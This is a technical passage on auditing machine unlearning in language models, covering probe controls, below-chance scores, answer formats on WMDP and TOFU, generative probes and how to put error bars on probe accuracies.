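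Such a classifier can succeed by detecting that a question is about dangerous pathogens, or that it looks like a specialist's exam question, without any information about the answer. If the same classifier worked on an unlearned model, this would show that the model still represents the topic, which a model trained without the hazardous texts would probably do too. The classifier's performance also depended on the format of its training data. When Thaker and colleagues trained it on the WMDP articles instead of the questions, it sorted the questions no better than chance.

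Goel and colleagues also used probes that predict membership of the forget set, but on TOFU, where questions inside and outside that set are of the same kind and concern invented authors. The sets can therefore be separated by name but not by topic. In tests by Thaker and colleagues, a filter that looked only for the names of forget-set authors caught between 92% and 100% of the forget questions and blocked none of the others. A membership probe could also rely on names if the same authors appeared in its training and test halves. Splitting the data by author would keep the names it had learned out of the test half.

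### Testing on a text that the probe has never seen

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, apply several controls at once. They train a two-way probe to tell memorised texts, which a model can recite word for word, from other texts. One memorised text is the opening of the MIT software licence.

Each memorised text has a paraphrase of the same length and style that the model can't recite. One of the memorised texts, a licence, begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied". A probe trained on a single pair reached 100% accuracy on every model, but it only had to tell two strings of words apart.

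Rupa and Andy test the probe on texts it was not trained on. They put each of 24 neutral openings in front of every text to create variation, and take the hidden state at the last token. They train a linear probe on all the pairs except one, and test it on the 24 memorised and 24 paraphrased versions of the remaining pair. Each pair serves once as the test pair, and the final score is the average. To do well, the probe has to rely on something that memorised texts have in common. This is a split by entity, with one entity in each test set.

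They compare the score with two nulls. The first, the *shuffled-label null*, comes from probes trained on shuffled labels and is near 0.5. For the second, the *paraphrase null*, they write a second paraphrase of every text and train the probe to tell the first paraphrase from the second. The model has memorised neither, so a probe that detected only memorisation would score 0.5. Instead, accuracy reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and about 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B. Presumably the second set of paraphrases shared patterns of wording that the probe could learn.

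The choice of null can therefore decide the result. If a probe on Mistral-7B scored 0.9 in a layer where the paraphrase null is 0.8, its score would be 0.4 above the shuffled-label null but only 0.1 above the paraphrase null. Rupa and Andy subtract the paraphrase null at each layer and call the difference the memorisation-specific gap. Averaged over layers, the gap was +0.347 for Pythia-70M, +0.191 for GPT-2 Medium and +0.297 for Mistral-7B.

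Some of that gap still does not come from memorisation. An untrained Pythia-70M with random weights had an average gap of +0.188 on a set of seven texts, compared with +0.323 for the trained model. The untrained model's gap was therefore 58% as large as the trained model's.

A probe can detect which words a network received even if the network is random. The paraphrase null may miss some of this because of how the paraphrases are worded. The MIT licence grants permission, but both of its paraphrases refuse it (the second begins "Authorization is hereby withheld"). A probe might learn from other licences to tell granting from refusing, and comparing the two paraphrases would not reveal this because both refuse.

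The trained model differs more clearly in where the gap occurs. With random weights, the gap was largest in the first layer (+0.327) and had vanished by the sixth (−0.042). In the trained model, it peaked in the fourth layer (+0.643) and was still +0.241 in the sixth. Rupa and Andy base their claims on the deeper layers, which seems right. When they matched the vocabulary of memorised and control continuations in a separate test, accuracy was only 0.590 to 0.727 across the layers. This suggests wording contributed a good deal to the higher scores.

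The main experiments used very few texts, with five pairs for Mistral-7B and seven or eight for the smaller models. The 48 versions of each pair differ only in their openings. For GPT-2 Medium, four of the seven texts are software licences, so a probe tested on one licence has trained on three others. The probe did at least as well on the other three texts, which is reassuring, but each of those was the only one of its kind. Resampling the neutral openings gave a narrow 95% interval for the average gap, from 0.184 to 0.203. Leaving out one text at a time gave values from 0.095 to 0.250, which is a better guide to how much the result depends on the choice of texts.

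Rupa and Andy also ran the test on 30 documents from the Pile, Pythia's public training corpus. The gap peaked at +0.413. However, 28 of the 30 documents came from GitHub, and the controls were documents the model reproduced poorly. The probe may have learned to recognise repetitive, predictable text as well as memorised text.

Their most useful experiment for an unlearning audit includes a clean model that never memorised the target texts. They trained a tiny transformer to recite nine secrets, then trained it further to imitate the clean model. The probability that it would recite a secret fell from 0.98 to less than 0.0001, but the probe still scored 0.922 at its best layer. That is 0.26 above the probe's best score on the clean model, 0.661, which is a stricter baseline than 0.5. This is fairly good evidence that something survived the further training, though only in a model with about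 800,000 parameters.

### Scores below chance

Rupa and Andy also propose an unlearning method that fits a probe at regular intervals during training and penalises the difference between memorised texts and their paraphrases along the direction the probe uses. When they trained a new probe on the resulting Pythia-70M model, its accuracy on held-out texts at the deepest layer was 0%.

A two-way probe without any information is right about half of the time. This probe is wrong every time, so the hidden states must still separate the classes, and swapping its two labels would make it right on every text. The unlearning reversed the readout without removing the information, which an auditor who looked only for low accuracy would mistake for complete erasure.

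A small example shows one way a newly trained probe can be consistently wrong. Suppose three memorised texts differ from their paraphrases by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, so the average difference is zero. A penalty on the difference might produce this average.

| Text left out | Average of the other two | Prediction for the text left out | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | −1 | lower | +2 |
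| second | +0.5 | higher | −1 |
| third | +0.5 | higher | −1 |

A probe that follows the average of its training texts is wrong all three times. After unlearning, the hidden states of every text still differ from those of its paraphrase. But the memorised texts no longer share a direction, so the reversed score isn't evidence of a feature common to memorised texts. Rupa and Andy don't discuss this possibility, and it may or may not have happened in their model.

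To avoid mistaking a reversal for erasure, they report the corrected accuracy $\max(\text{acc},\,1-\text{acc})$, which turns 0% into 100%. This number can never fall below 0.5, so luck in either direction raises it. Imagine that an uninformative probe gets each of seven texts right or wrong like the toss of a coin. Out of 128 equally likely outcomes, 70 split the texts 4 to 3, 42 split them 5 to 2, 14 split them 6 to 1, and 2 are unanimous. The average corrected accuracy is

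$$\frac{70\times 4+42\times 5+14\times 6+2\times 7}{128\times 7}\approx 0.656.$$

Rupa and Andy get the same figure from a simulation, and 0.572 for thirty texts. Picking the best of several layers raises the figure further. They permuted the labels 200 times and took the best corrected accuracy over five layers of Pythia-70M each time. The 95th percentile was 0.929, so a best score of 0.90 is not evidence that the probe has detected anything.

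This null also affects their comparison of published unlearning methods. At the deepest layer of Pythia-70M, corrected accuracy was 0.929 for the base model, 0.929 after three of the methods and 0.857 after RMU. Rupa and Andy read this as a sign that none of the methods reached the stored text. But the base model's score only equals the 95th percentile of the null. That percentile is for the best of five layers, so the threshold for one layer chosen in advance would be lower. The scores are also coarse. Since 0.929 is 13 out of 14 and 0.857 is 12 out of 14, the drop after RMU could be due to a single text.

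A score slightly below chance is usually noise. After the new method, accuracy on Mistral-7B was 0.417 at two layers, which corrects to 0.583 (1 − 0.417). With so few texts, an uninformative probe would average more than 0.583 after the same correction.

The correction doesn't transfer directly to a letter probe, because ruling out one letter still leaves three. If a letter probe is right 10% of the time, an attacker who guesses at random among the other three letters will be right $0.90/3 = 30\%$ of the time. If the right letter always ranks last, an attacker can reach 100% by choosing the lowest-ranked letter. The earlier check of how often a model ranks the right answer last is therefore also useful for a probe that scores well below 25%.

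### What each control rules out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per entity | The probe can recognise entities and memorise their labels, if the control score is at chance | Length, style and other cues that don't depend on the entity |
| Shuffled labels | Luck, and the advantage of guessing the commonest label | Every real link between hidden states and labels, including topic and wording |
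| Split by entity | Facts about one author or virus helping with another question about it | Templates and answer styles that all entities share |
| Paraphrase null | Differences in wording that any two versions of a text would have | Differences that separate the original from both paraphrases |
| Random weights | A signal that comes only from the input words and the architecture | Topic or style that only a trained model represents clearly |
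| Trained model without the forget set | Most signals that don't depend on the forget set | Differences between training runs |
| Corrected accuracy with its own null | Mistaking a reversed readout for erasure | Whether the signal is knowledge or a cue |

Apart from the correction for reversed scores, these controls guard against reading too much into a high score but offer little protection against a probe that misses information that is present. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it recited a planted string with an average probability of about 99% per token. A probe they had trained on the model's naturally memorised texts scored the planted string at 0.500 in every layer except one, where it scored 0.521.

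## Knowledge that a probe at chance can miss

An auditor who relies on a score at chance assumes that any remaining knowledge would have raised the score.

A linear probe can sometimes detect information that a model's answers don't reveal. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions and was right on exactly half of them, but a probe on its hidden states was right 89.8% of the time. Some of the probe's accuracy came from the wording of the conclusions, but an auditor who only counted correct answers would have missed everything the probe detected.

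A linear probe can also miss information that is present in the hidden state. Suppose the state contains two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the right answer is A when the signs match and B when they differ. The two numbers together determine the answer, but neither predicts it alone, so training would set both weights to about zero and the probe's accuracy would be at chance.

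RMU models seem to keep knowledge that the usual audit misses. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio. After fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the base model's 64.4%. Five samples could hardly have taught it the answers to about 400 more questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. These scores come from the model's answers rather than from probes, but Li and colleagues had found letter probes close to chance at every layer of their own RMU models.

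### Letters, text and free writing

How much knowledge an auditor finds also depends on the form of the answer. *Letter scoring*, the usual method for WMDP, takes the likeliest of the four letters after a prompt $p$ that lists the options:

$$\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell\mid p).$$

*Text scoring* works like the cloze version of WMDP-Bio. After a prompt $q$ with only the question, the evaluator picks the option $a$ with the highest average log-probability per token:

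$$\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a\mid q),$$

where $|a|$ is the option's length in tokens. If the two tokens of "the heart" have log-probabilities of −1.0 and −0.6, the option scores −0.8, and it beats "the kidney" at −1.0 and −1.4, which scores −1.2. In *free generation* the model writes an answer in its own words, and a person or another program judges whether it is right.

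Blind guessing gives 25% accuracy under letter and text scoring, but close to 0% on most questions under free generation, because the model has no list of answers to choose from.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tested how much the answer format matters when an evaluator adds an optimised input to the prompt. With the same input, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP-Bio by letter and 26.3% by generated text. The letter score suggests that a lot of knowledge survived, but the generated-text score looks like chance.

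Whether 26.3% is chance depends on how the researchers measured it. In the main text they describe judging open-ended answers, but the chart caption refers to the "maximum text" method, their name for text scoring. If the model was choosing among four texts, 26.3% is about what guessing would give. If it was writing freely, it correctly answered about 335 of 1,273 specialist questions, which is a lot for a model that is supposed to have lost the subject.

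### What a gap between formats can mean

Hidden knowledge could explain the gap. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing it, and a student who can't name the organ that pumps blood may still pick the heart from a list. The optimised input might have restored enough of the model's knowledge for it to recognise right answers but not to write them.

The other explanation is that the input only changed how the model chooses letters. It might have repaired the link between options and letters, or made the model favour the longest option. Neither change would help the model write about biology.

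The researchers add a third possibility, that the input carried information about the answers. They estimate that the answers behind a score of 55% would take about 1,430 bits to write down, and that the input could hold about 1,500. This capacity doesn't show that the input contained the answers, so they also ran an experiment. They trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, optimised an input on that copy, and gave the input to the original model. The original's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8% with its weights unchanged. The input may have carried over answers from the copy, or it may have helped the original use knowledge or cues it already had.

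Fine-tuning produced a similar gap. Unlearned models tended to return to the base model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio when scored by answer letter, but not when scored by answer text, particularly after NPO. The researchers conclude that a recovered letter score can't establish that the information is in the model. That caution applies less to the five-sample experiment because it added so little.

Applying the same optimised input or fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge would separate these explanations. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could be used for this. If their letter scores rose as much as the unlearned model's, the gain would come from the format or the added information.

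### How the format changes the ranking

The same researchers compared a base Zephyr-7B with RMU and NPO versions on the first 100 questions of each part of WMDP. For each question, they looked for the shortest optimised input that led the model to the right answer, and counted a success if the input was short enough. They used three definitions of a right answer.

| A right answer means | RMU against the base model | NPO against the base model |
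|---|---|---|
| The right letter is likelier than the other three | slightly fewer successes | slightly fewer successes |
| The right letter is likelier than every other token | far fewer | far fewer |
| The model writes out the text of the right option | fewer | more |

The first two definitions differ only in which tokens the right letter must outscore. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to the token "I", as in "I don't know", 0.20 to the right letter and 0.05 to each of the other letters. The model succeeds under the first definition but fails under the second because "I" outscores the right letter, although its knowledge is the same in both cases.

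For written answers, the researchers also divided the answer's length by the length of the shortest input that produced it, so a lower ratio means the answer is harder to extract. On biology, the median ratio was 2.50 for the base model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU. NPO made the answers harder to extract by this measure but tended to make them easier to extract by the success count. These are rough estimates from 100 questions per subject, but they do not support ranking methods by letter accuracy alone.

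Results also differ between question formats without any optimised input. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* found more errors after unlearning on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice ones. Guessing would produce the opposite pattern, with error rates of 50% on true-or-false questions and 75% on multiple-choice ones. Error rates also fell sharply when questions about a claim were worded differently from those in the unlearning data. An auditor who tests only the original wording could therefore mistake an effect limited to that wording for a general loss of knowledge.

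### Answers that are not a letter

Letter scoring always returns a letter, even if the model would have written something else. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 unlearning methods on multiple-choice and open questions, and argues that very different behaviours can produce the same multiple-choice result. In one example, the open answers are malformed and meaningless.

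An evaluator who reads the written output has to decide what to do with such answers. Jang and colleagues, whose RMU model gave a valid letter only about 40% of the time, assigned the unparseable answers a score of 25%. If a share $v$ of the answers is valid and a share $a$ of those is right, this rule gives

$$v\,a + (1-v)\times 0.25 = 0.25 + v\,(a-0.25).$$

For a given $a$, the score's distance from chance is proportional to $v$. With $v=0.4$ and $a=0.4$, the score is 31%, so a 15-point lead over chance on the valid answers becomes a 6-point lead overall. A model that gave a valid letter on one question in ten and was right on 80% of those would score 30.5%.

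Counting unparseable answers as wrong would give the first model 16%, which looks worse than guessing. Dropping them would give 40%, but only for the questions the model answered in the right format, which may be easier. The 25% rule did little harm here because the model's letter logits were right on 25.2% of the questions with invalid answers. Evaluators can't assume this will hold, so they should report the share of valid answers next to the score.

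### A probe that writes its answers

A letter probe avoids unparseable answers, but it can only ever name a letter. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a *generative probe* instead. They took the output layer of an unlearned model, attached it to the hidden states of one layer and retrained it to write the right answers, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. For a question $q$ with answer tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, training minimises

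$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\left[-\sum_t \log P_{W^{(\ell)}}\!\left(a_t \mid h^{(\ell)}(q,a_{<t})\right)\right],$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after the question and the answer so far, and $W^{(\ell)}$ is the retrained output layer.

They argue that a model can fail a multiple-choice test if unlearning disturbs the ranking of a few tokens at a single position. The hidden states might still contain everything needed to write the answer. This is a good argument against scoring the model's own letters. It is weaker against a letter probe, which learns new weights and can undo a simple reshuffling of the four logits. But the letter probe still reads one position, whereas a written answer draws on a new hidden state for every token.

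Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that outputs can conceal what hidden states contain. In their model, information $S$ about the answer shifts the last hidden state along a direction $v$. If the output matrix turns that shift into an equal change in every logit, the softmax cancels it and the output stays the same. When the changes are only nearly equal, within $\varepsilon$ of a common value, the theorem gives

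$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The left side is the information about $S$ in the next token $Z$, given the context $C$, and $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each value of $S$. At $\varepsilon=0$, the output contains no information about $S$ given $C$, however much the hidden state contains.

The theorem shows that such concealment is possible, not that any unlearning method causes it. A companion bound on the information in the hidden state also assumes that $S$ varies continuously. For a finite list of answers, that bound falls to zero and is uninformative, although the general point still holds. A letter probe on the last hidden state could read the direction $v$ directly, so the theorem weakens the case for output scores more than the case for probes. A probe on logits, like the one that Liu and colleagues used, would miss the shift if the output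 matrix mapped it to zero.

### Results by layer

Across the layers of three models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%.

The TOFU experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 400 questions about 20 invented authors. Another language model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. For almost all unlearning methods tested, including NPO and RMU, probes on hidden layers recovered more knowledge than the model's own output did.

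MUSE-News, a benchmark built from news articles, tests whether a model can continue an article word for word and whether it can answer questions about the news. Before unlearning, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 56.3 on continuing articles, measured by overlap with the true text. NPO lowered this score to 0.3, but probes still recovered substantial stretches of text at several layers. On the news questions, probes at the final layers did better than the models' outputs.

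One question asks in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, as did probes on two other unlearned models. This is suggestive, but all three probes were trained on the same answers and could share a bias towards certain years. If the split covered the benchmark's 100 news questions, only 20 were left for testing, so each counted for five percentage points of accuracy.

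For WMDP-Bio, the researchers removed the options from the questions, and a language model graded the written answers for how much hazardous knowledge they contained. The two kinds of probe disagree most directly on this test. RMU looked the most thorough when Zephyr-7B answered by letter, scoring 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO) and 42.5% for NPO, but it leaked substantially more than either under the generative probe. Since RMU had also done well in the letter-probe audit, Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that linear classifiers can miss knowledge that remains after unlearning.

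As with the letter probe, only the layers that RMU changed and those after them count in that comparison, because recovering information from earlier layers doesn't show that it passes through the changed ones.

### The missing reference

A generative probe trains on hundreds of right answers, so it can learn what they usually look like. It might pick up common genres and professions on TOFU, or virology vocabulary on WMDP-Bio, and a lenient judge could give partial credit for these. It also has far more capacity than a letter probe. For Zephyr-7B, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the retrained output layer has about 131 million weights, about 8,000 times as many as the letter probe.

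The obvious control is to train the same probe on a model that never learned the forget set. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this control or a probe on a model with random weights. The comparison model, "Original", is the model before unlearning, so it shows how high a probe can score when the knowledge is present but provides no baseline for when it is absent.

The control would have been easy to run on TOFU, where retraining a reference model takes little compute. If probes recovered 30% of the answers from an unlearned model and 22% from the reference, only the 8-point difference would be evidence of surviving knowledge. The split also matters, because each of the 20 authors has 20 questions and the paper doesn't mention keeping each author's questions on the same side of the split.

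The lack of a floor also affects the evaluation of PARS, the unlearning method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, which trains the model against generative probes. They claim "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, but in their results table the share of correct answers falls from 26.7% before unlearning to 13.0% after. Whether 13.0% is complete forgetting depends on what the reference would score.

The relearning tests don't show whether the NPO model retained the text it was meant to forget. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, its word-for-word score on MUSE-News rose from 0.3 to 41.5, but some of that rise may be new learning. The SimNPO model's score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, well above the 56.3 that the model scored before any unlearning, so fine-tuning must have taught that model something new.

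### Whether the generative probe is a stronger test

A model may recognise the right option among four without being able to write it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, for example, beat chance on the robust WMDP-Bio questions only when they saw the options. Reisizadeh and colleagues call their probe a "strictly stronger" measure of leakage than classification, but that would require it to find everything a letter probe finds, and there is no reason to expect this.

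The generative probe is a different test with different weaknesses. It doesn't depend on answer letters and can collect information over many tokens, but it requires recall, relies on a judge and can learn more from its own training data. Its results are a good reason to doubt the letter probe's result on RMU, but without a reference, they are weaker evidence of how much knowledge RMU left behind.

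### What a letter probe at chance does establish

If the same procedure works well on the base model, a letter probe at chance on the unlearned model shows that unlearning changed the activations at the probed layer and token, so that a linear classifier can no longer learn from the training questions to read the right letter there. Unlike a count of the model's answers, this result rules out the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model still computes the right letter at that point but a later refusal covers it up.

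The probe could score at chance even if the model knows the right option but no longer knows its letter, can write the answer in words, or regains the knowledge after a little fine-tuning. The probe may also have had too few questions to learn from. For RMU, the five-sample experiment makes the return of knowledge a practical concern. Li and colleagues suspect that their method may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and this suspicion fits the experiment better than the conclusion they drew from the probe.

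## How precise one probe accuracy is

A probe that gets 178 of the 637 test questions in WMDP-Bio right has an accuracy of 28%. On a different 637 questions on the same subject, it might have got 165 or 190 right. An audit result therefore needs a range as well as an accuracy, and on test sets of the usual size the range is often wider than the differences that auditors interpret.

### The standard error

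Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that someone could have asked. The auditor wants to know $p$, the probe's accuracy on the whole pool. A question drawn from the pool scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that score is $p(1-p)$. If the $n$ questions are independent, their variances add up to $np(1-p)$. Turning the total into an accuracy means dividing by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the *standard error*:

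$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of draws give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. For a true accuracy of 25%, that works out as follows.

| Test questions | Where the number comes from | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | smallest TOFU forget set | 6.8 points | 13.4 points |
| 200 | middle TOFU forget set | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 400 | largest TOFU forget set | 2.2 | 4.2 |
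| 637 | half of WMDP-Bio | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 994 | half of WMDP-Cyber | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The probe with 28% accuracy is 3 points above the 25% chance level, which is within the 3.4-point margin. A probe without any information would get 178 or more questions right about one time in twenty. But the interval around 28% runs from 24.5% to 31.5%, so the result also fits a true accuracy of 31%. Li and colleagues describe their probes as slightly better than random, but luck may or may not explain the difference on the biology half. The same small excess at many layers is weaker evidence than the same excess in independent tests, because every layer's probe is tested on the same questions and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states.

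Halving the interval takes four times as many questions, and a half-width of one point would take about 7,200 questions, roughly twice as many as WMDP contains. Li and colleagues held back 122 especially sensitive biology questions and found that their models scored about the same on these as on WMDP-Bio, both before and after unlearning. At 25% accuracy, 122 questions give a half-width of 7.7 points, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

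Miller suggests an easy way to get a more precise estimate, which is to score the probability of the right answer instead of counting right and wrong choices. Suppose a probe's probability for the right answer averages 0.25 and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.06. Over 637 questions, the half-width of that average is about 0.5 points. This is a different measure from accuracy, though, and most of the added precision disappears if the probe has fitted its training half so closely that its probabilities are all near 0 or 1.

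### Forty questions and the Wilson interval

Suppose a probe gets 13 of 40 questions right, or 32.5%. The formula then gives a standard error of 7.4 points and an interval from 18.0% to 47.0%.

This interval is flawed because it uses the observed accuracy to estimate the error in that same accuracy. If a probe gets none of the 40 questions right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though 40 questions cannot show that the true accuracy is exactly zero.

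The *Wilson interval* avoids this by working out the standard error at each candidate value $\theta$ for the true accuracy. It keeps every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{p}-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed accuracy and $z = 1.96$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $\theta$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})+z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

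For 13 of 40, the centre is $(0.325+0.048)/1.096 = 0.340$ and the half-width is 0.139, so the interval runs from 20.1% to 48.0%. For 0 of 40, it runs from 0% to 8.8%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both intervals on simulated results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the plain 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the questions, also contained it less than 95% of the time on small sets, while the Wilson interval did well.

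Their simulation spread the true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1, and the plain interval performs worst near those two ends. For a true accuracy of 25% and 40 independent questions, coverage calculated from exact binomial probabilities is about 94.5% for the plain interval and 95.8% for Wilson's. The choice of interval therefore hardly matters for a letter probe near chance, and both intervals for 13 of 40 contain 25%. It matters more for a generative probe, whose chance level is close to zero. Wrongly assuming that the questions are independent can cause a much larger error than choosing the wrong interval.

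### Questions about the same author

For each invented author in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024), GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers together from a list of attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. The standard forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions therefore cover only 2, 10 and 20 authors. If unlearning fails for one author, it will probably fail on many of that author's questions. These related questions make a probe's score less precise, even if each author's questions stay on one side of the train-test split. If they fall on both sides, they can also raise the score.

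Suppose the questions come in groups of $m$, and the scores of two questions from the same group have a correlation $\rho$. Each of the $n$ questions has $m-1$ partners, and each partnership adds $\rho\,p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total. The variance of the accuracy becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. With $m=20$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.1, it is 2.9, so 200 questions carry as much information as about 69 independent ones. The half-width grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.9}$, from 6.0 to 10.2 points.

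| TOFU questions | Authors | Half-width at $\rho = 0$ | At $\rho = 0.1$ | At $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 13.4 points | 22.9 points | 34.7 points |
| 200 | 10 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 11.0 |

Nobody seems to have published $\rho$ for a probe on TOFU, but it can be estimated for ordinary tests from Miller's figures. Allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same school maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. Squaring each factor gives the design effect, which implies $\rho$ of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The assumed 0.1 is at the low end of these estimates.

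The value of $\rho$ may well differ between a probe near chance and a model that can do the task. If the hidden states hold nothing and the right letters are random, the scores are independent and $\rho$ is zero, however the questions are grouped. The simple formula is then fine for testing whether the probe is *exactly* at chance. It gives too narrow an interval when some knowledge has survived unevenly, which is the case an auditor worries about. If unlearning removes all knowledge of nine out of ten authors and leaves the tenth intact, a perfect probe gets that author's 20 questions right and a quarter of the other 180, for a total of 32.5%. Here $\rho$ is 0.23, and the half-width is 15 points, against 6.5 from the simple formula. A different ten authors might have included none that survived (25%) or two (40%).

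Whether the auditor should count this depends on the claim. Someone who asked for their own data to be deleted doesn't care how well the method works on other people's data, so the auditor can treat the authors as fixed. A claim that the method works in general needs the wider interval.

In practice an auditor can skip the guess about $\rho$ and compute a *clustered standard error* from the single-question scores. Miller's formula is

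$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Bigr)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the groups, $s_i$ is the score of question $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the overall accuracy. (Miller writes the inner square as a double sum.) *evalci* (2026), a Python library, has this built in.

The formula needs many groups. Suppose the 13 right answers out of 40 were 7 for one author and 6 for the other. Each author's total is then half a question from the average, so the standard error is 1.8 points and the half-width is 3.5, a quarter of what the simple formula gave. If both authors had the same number right, the standard error and half-width would be zero, even though two authors who happen to agree are almost no evidence of how much authors vary.

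Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with few groups. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy had the right coverage, but the simulated data came from the distributions this model assumes, which favors it. With only two authors, no method can estimate the uncertainty well. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) nevertheless runs its adversarial and multilingual tests on the 40-question set. These tests don't use probes, but the same arithmetic applies.

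WMDP's questions also fall into groups, but the groups are not labeled. In the first release, nearly half of the cybersecurity questions belonged to three categories: reviewing assembly code, reviewing functions and dissecting network packets. A probe may well get questions in the same category right or wrong together.

### What the interval leaves out

A binomial interval treats only the test questions as random and holds the model and the trained probe fixed, but other factors could also have varied. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist in which authors should state which factors their error bars capture, such as the train-test split or the overall run. The factors for a probe audit are listed below.

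| Source of variation | How an auditor can measure it | Does a binomial interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | the formulas above | Yes, if the questions are independent |
| Train-test split | repeat with new random halves | Only the choice of test questions |
| Probe training | retrain from new starting weights | No |
| Unlearning seed | unlearn the base model again | No |
| Choice of forget set | unlearn other authors or documents | No |

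Variation from probe training is the easiest to remove. Adding a penalty on the squared weights gives the probe's loss a single minimum, so every run that reaches it produces the same probe. Without the penalty, a probe that can fit its training half perfectly has no best set of weights, so its test accuracy depends on when training stops.

To measure how much the accuracy depends on the random split, an auditor can repeat the audit with twenty random halves and report the average and the spread. The spread doesn't replace the standard error, since all the halves come from the same 1,273 questions.

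An auditor judging one released model can ignore the unlearning seed, because nobody will use a model from another run. A researcher recommending RMU as a method has to account for the seed, because RMU draws a new random direction in each run. If accuracy varied between runs with a hypothetical standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard error for one run on half of WMDP-Bio would be $\sqrt{1.7^2+2^2}$, or 2.6 points. The half-width for the method's accuracy would then be 5.2 points instead of 3.4.

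### How much the choice of forget set matters

There is some direct evidence on forget sets, but it comes from much smaller models and uses a different measure. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) trained small classifiers on ten tabular datasets, for example to predict people's income, and then unlearned some of the records.

Their measure takes the hidden state of each forgotten record in the last layer before the output and finds the most similar hidden state among the retained records. It then ranks that similarity among the similarities between retained records and their own nearest neighbours. The score is the average rank, expressed as a fraction. A score of 0.50 means that forgotten records look like retained ones by this measure, and a higher score suggests that the model still stores information about them. The score isn't a probe accuracy, so the numbers below can't go into the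 error bar of a WMDP audit.

Cosma and Finke repeated the whole procedure on each table with five random forget sets at each of three sizes, 3,000 runs in all. With 1,000 or more forgotten records, the standard deviation across the five sets was never above 0.015. With at most 12, it ranged from 0.018 to 0.112, and the largest value came from a table about wine quality with 12 forgotten records. A standard deviation of 0.112 is large for this measure, since the average scores of the four unlearning methods all fell between 0.506 and 0.538.

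Most of that spread probably comes from averaging few items. If ranks were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of 12 would have a standard deviation of 0.083, and the average of 1,000 one of 0.009. Five choices are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so the 0.018 and the 0.112 may differ partly by chance. The four main methods still lack repeat runs with different unlearning seeds. For a fifth method, which trains the model to imitate a random network on the forgotten records, using three different random networks changed the score by less than 0.007.

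The study's runs were also grouped, with ten runs of each method for each of the ten tables, and about 89% of the variance in the score lay between tables. The design effect is $1+9\times 0.89$, or about 9, so a hundred runs give about as much precision as eleven independent ones. Another of the paper's measures compares hidden states with those of a retrained reference. On that measure, the trace was significant ($p<0.001$) in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size when the test pooled the hundred runs, and significant in 10 of the 12 when the test accounted for the tables.

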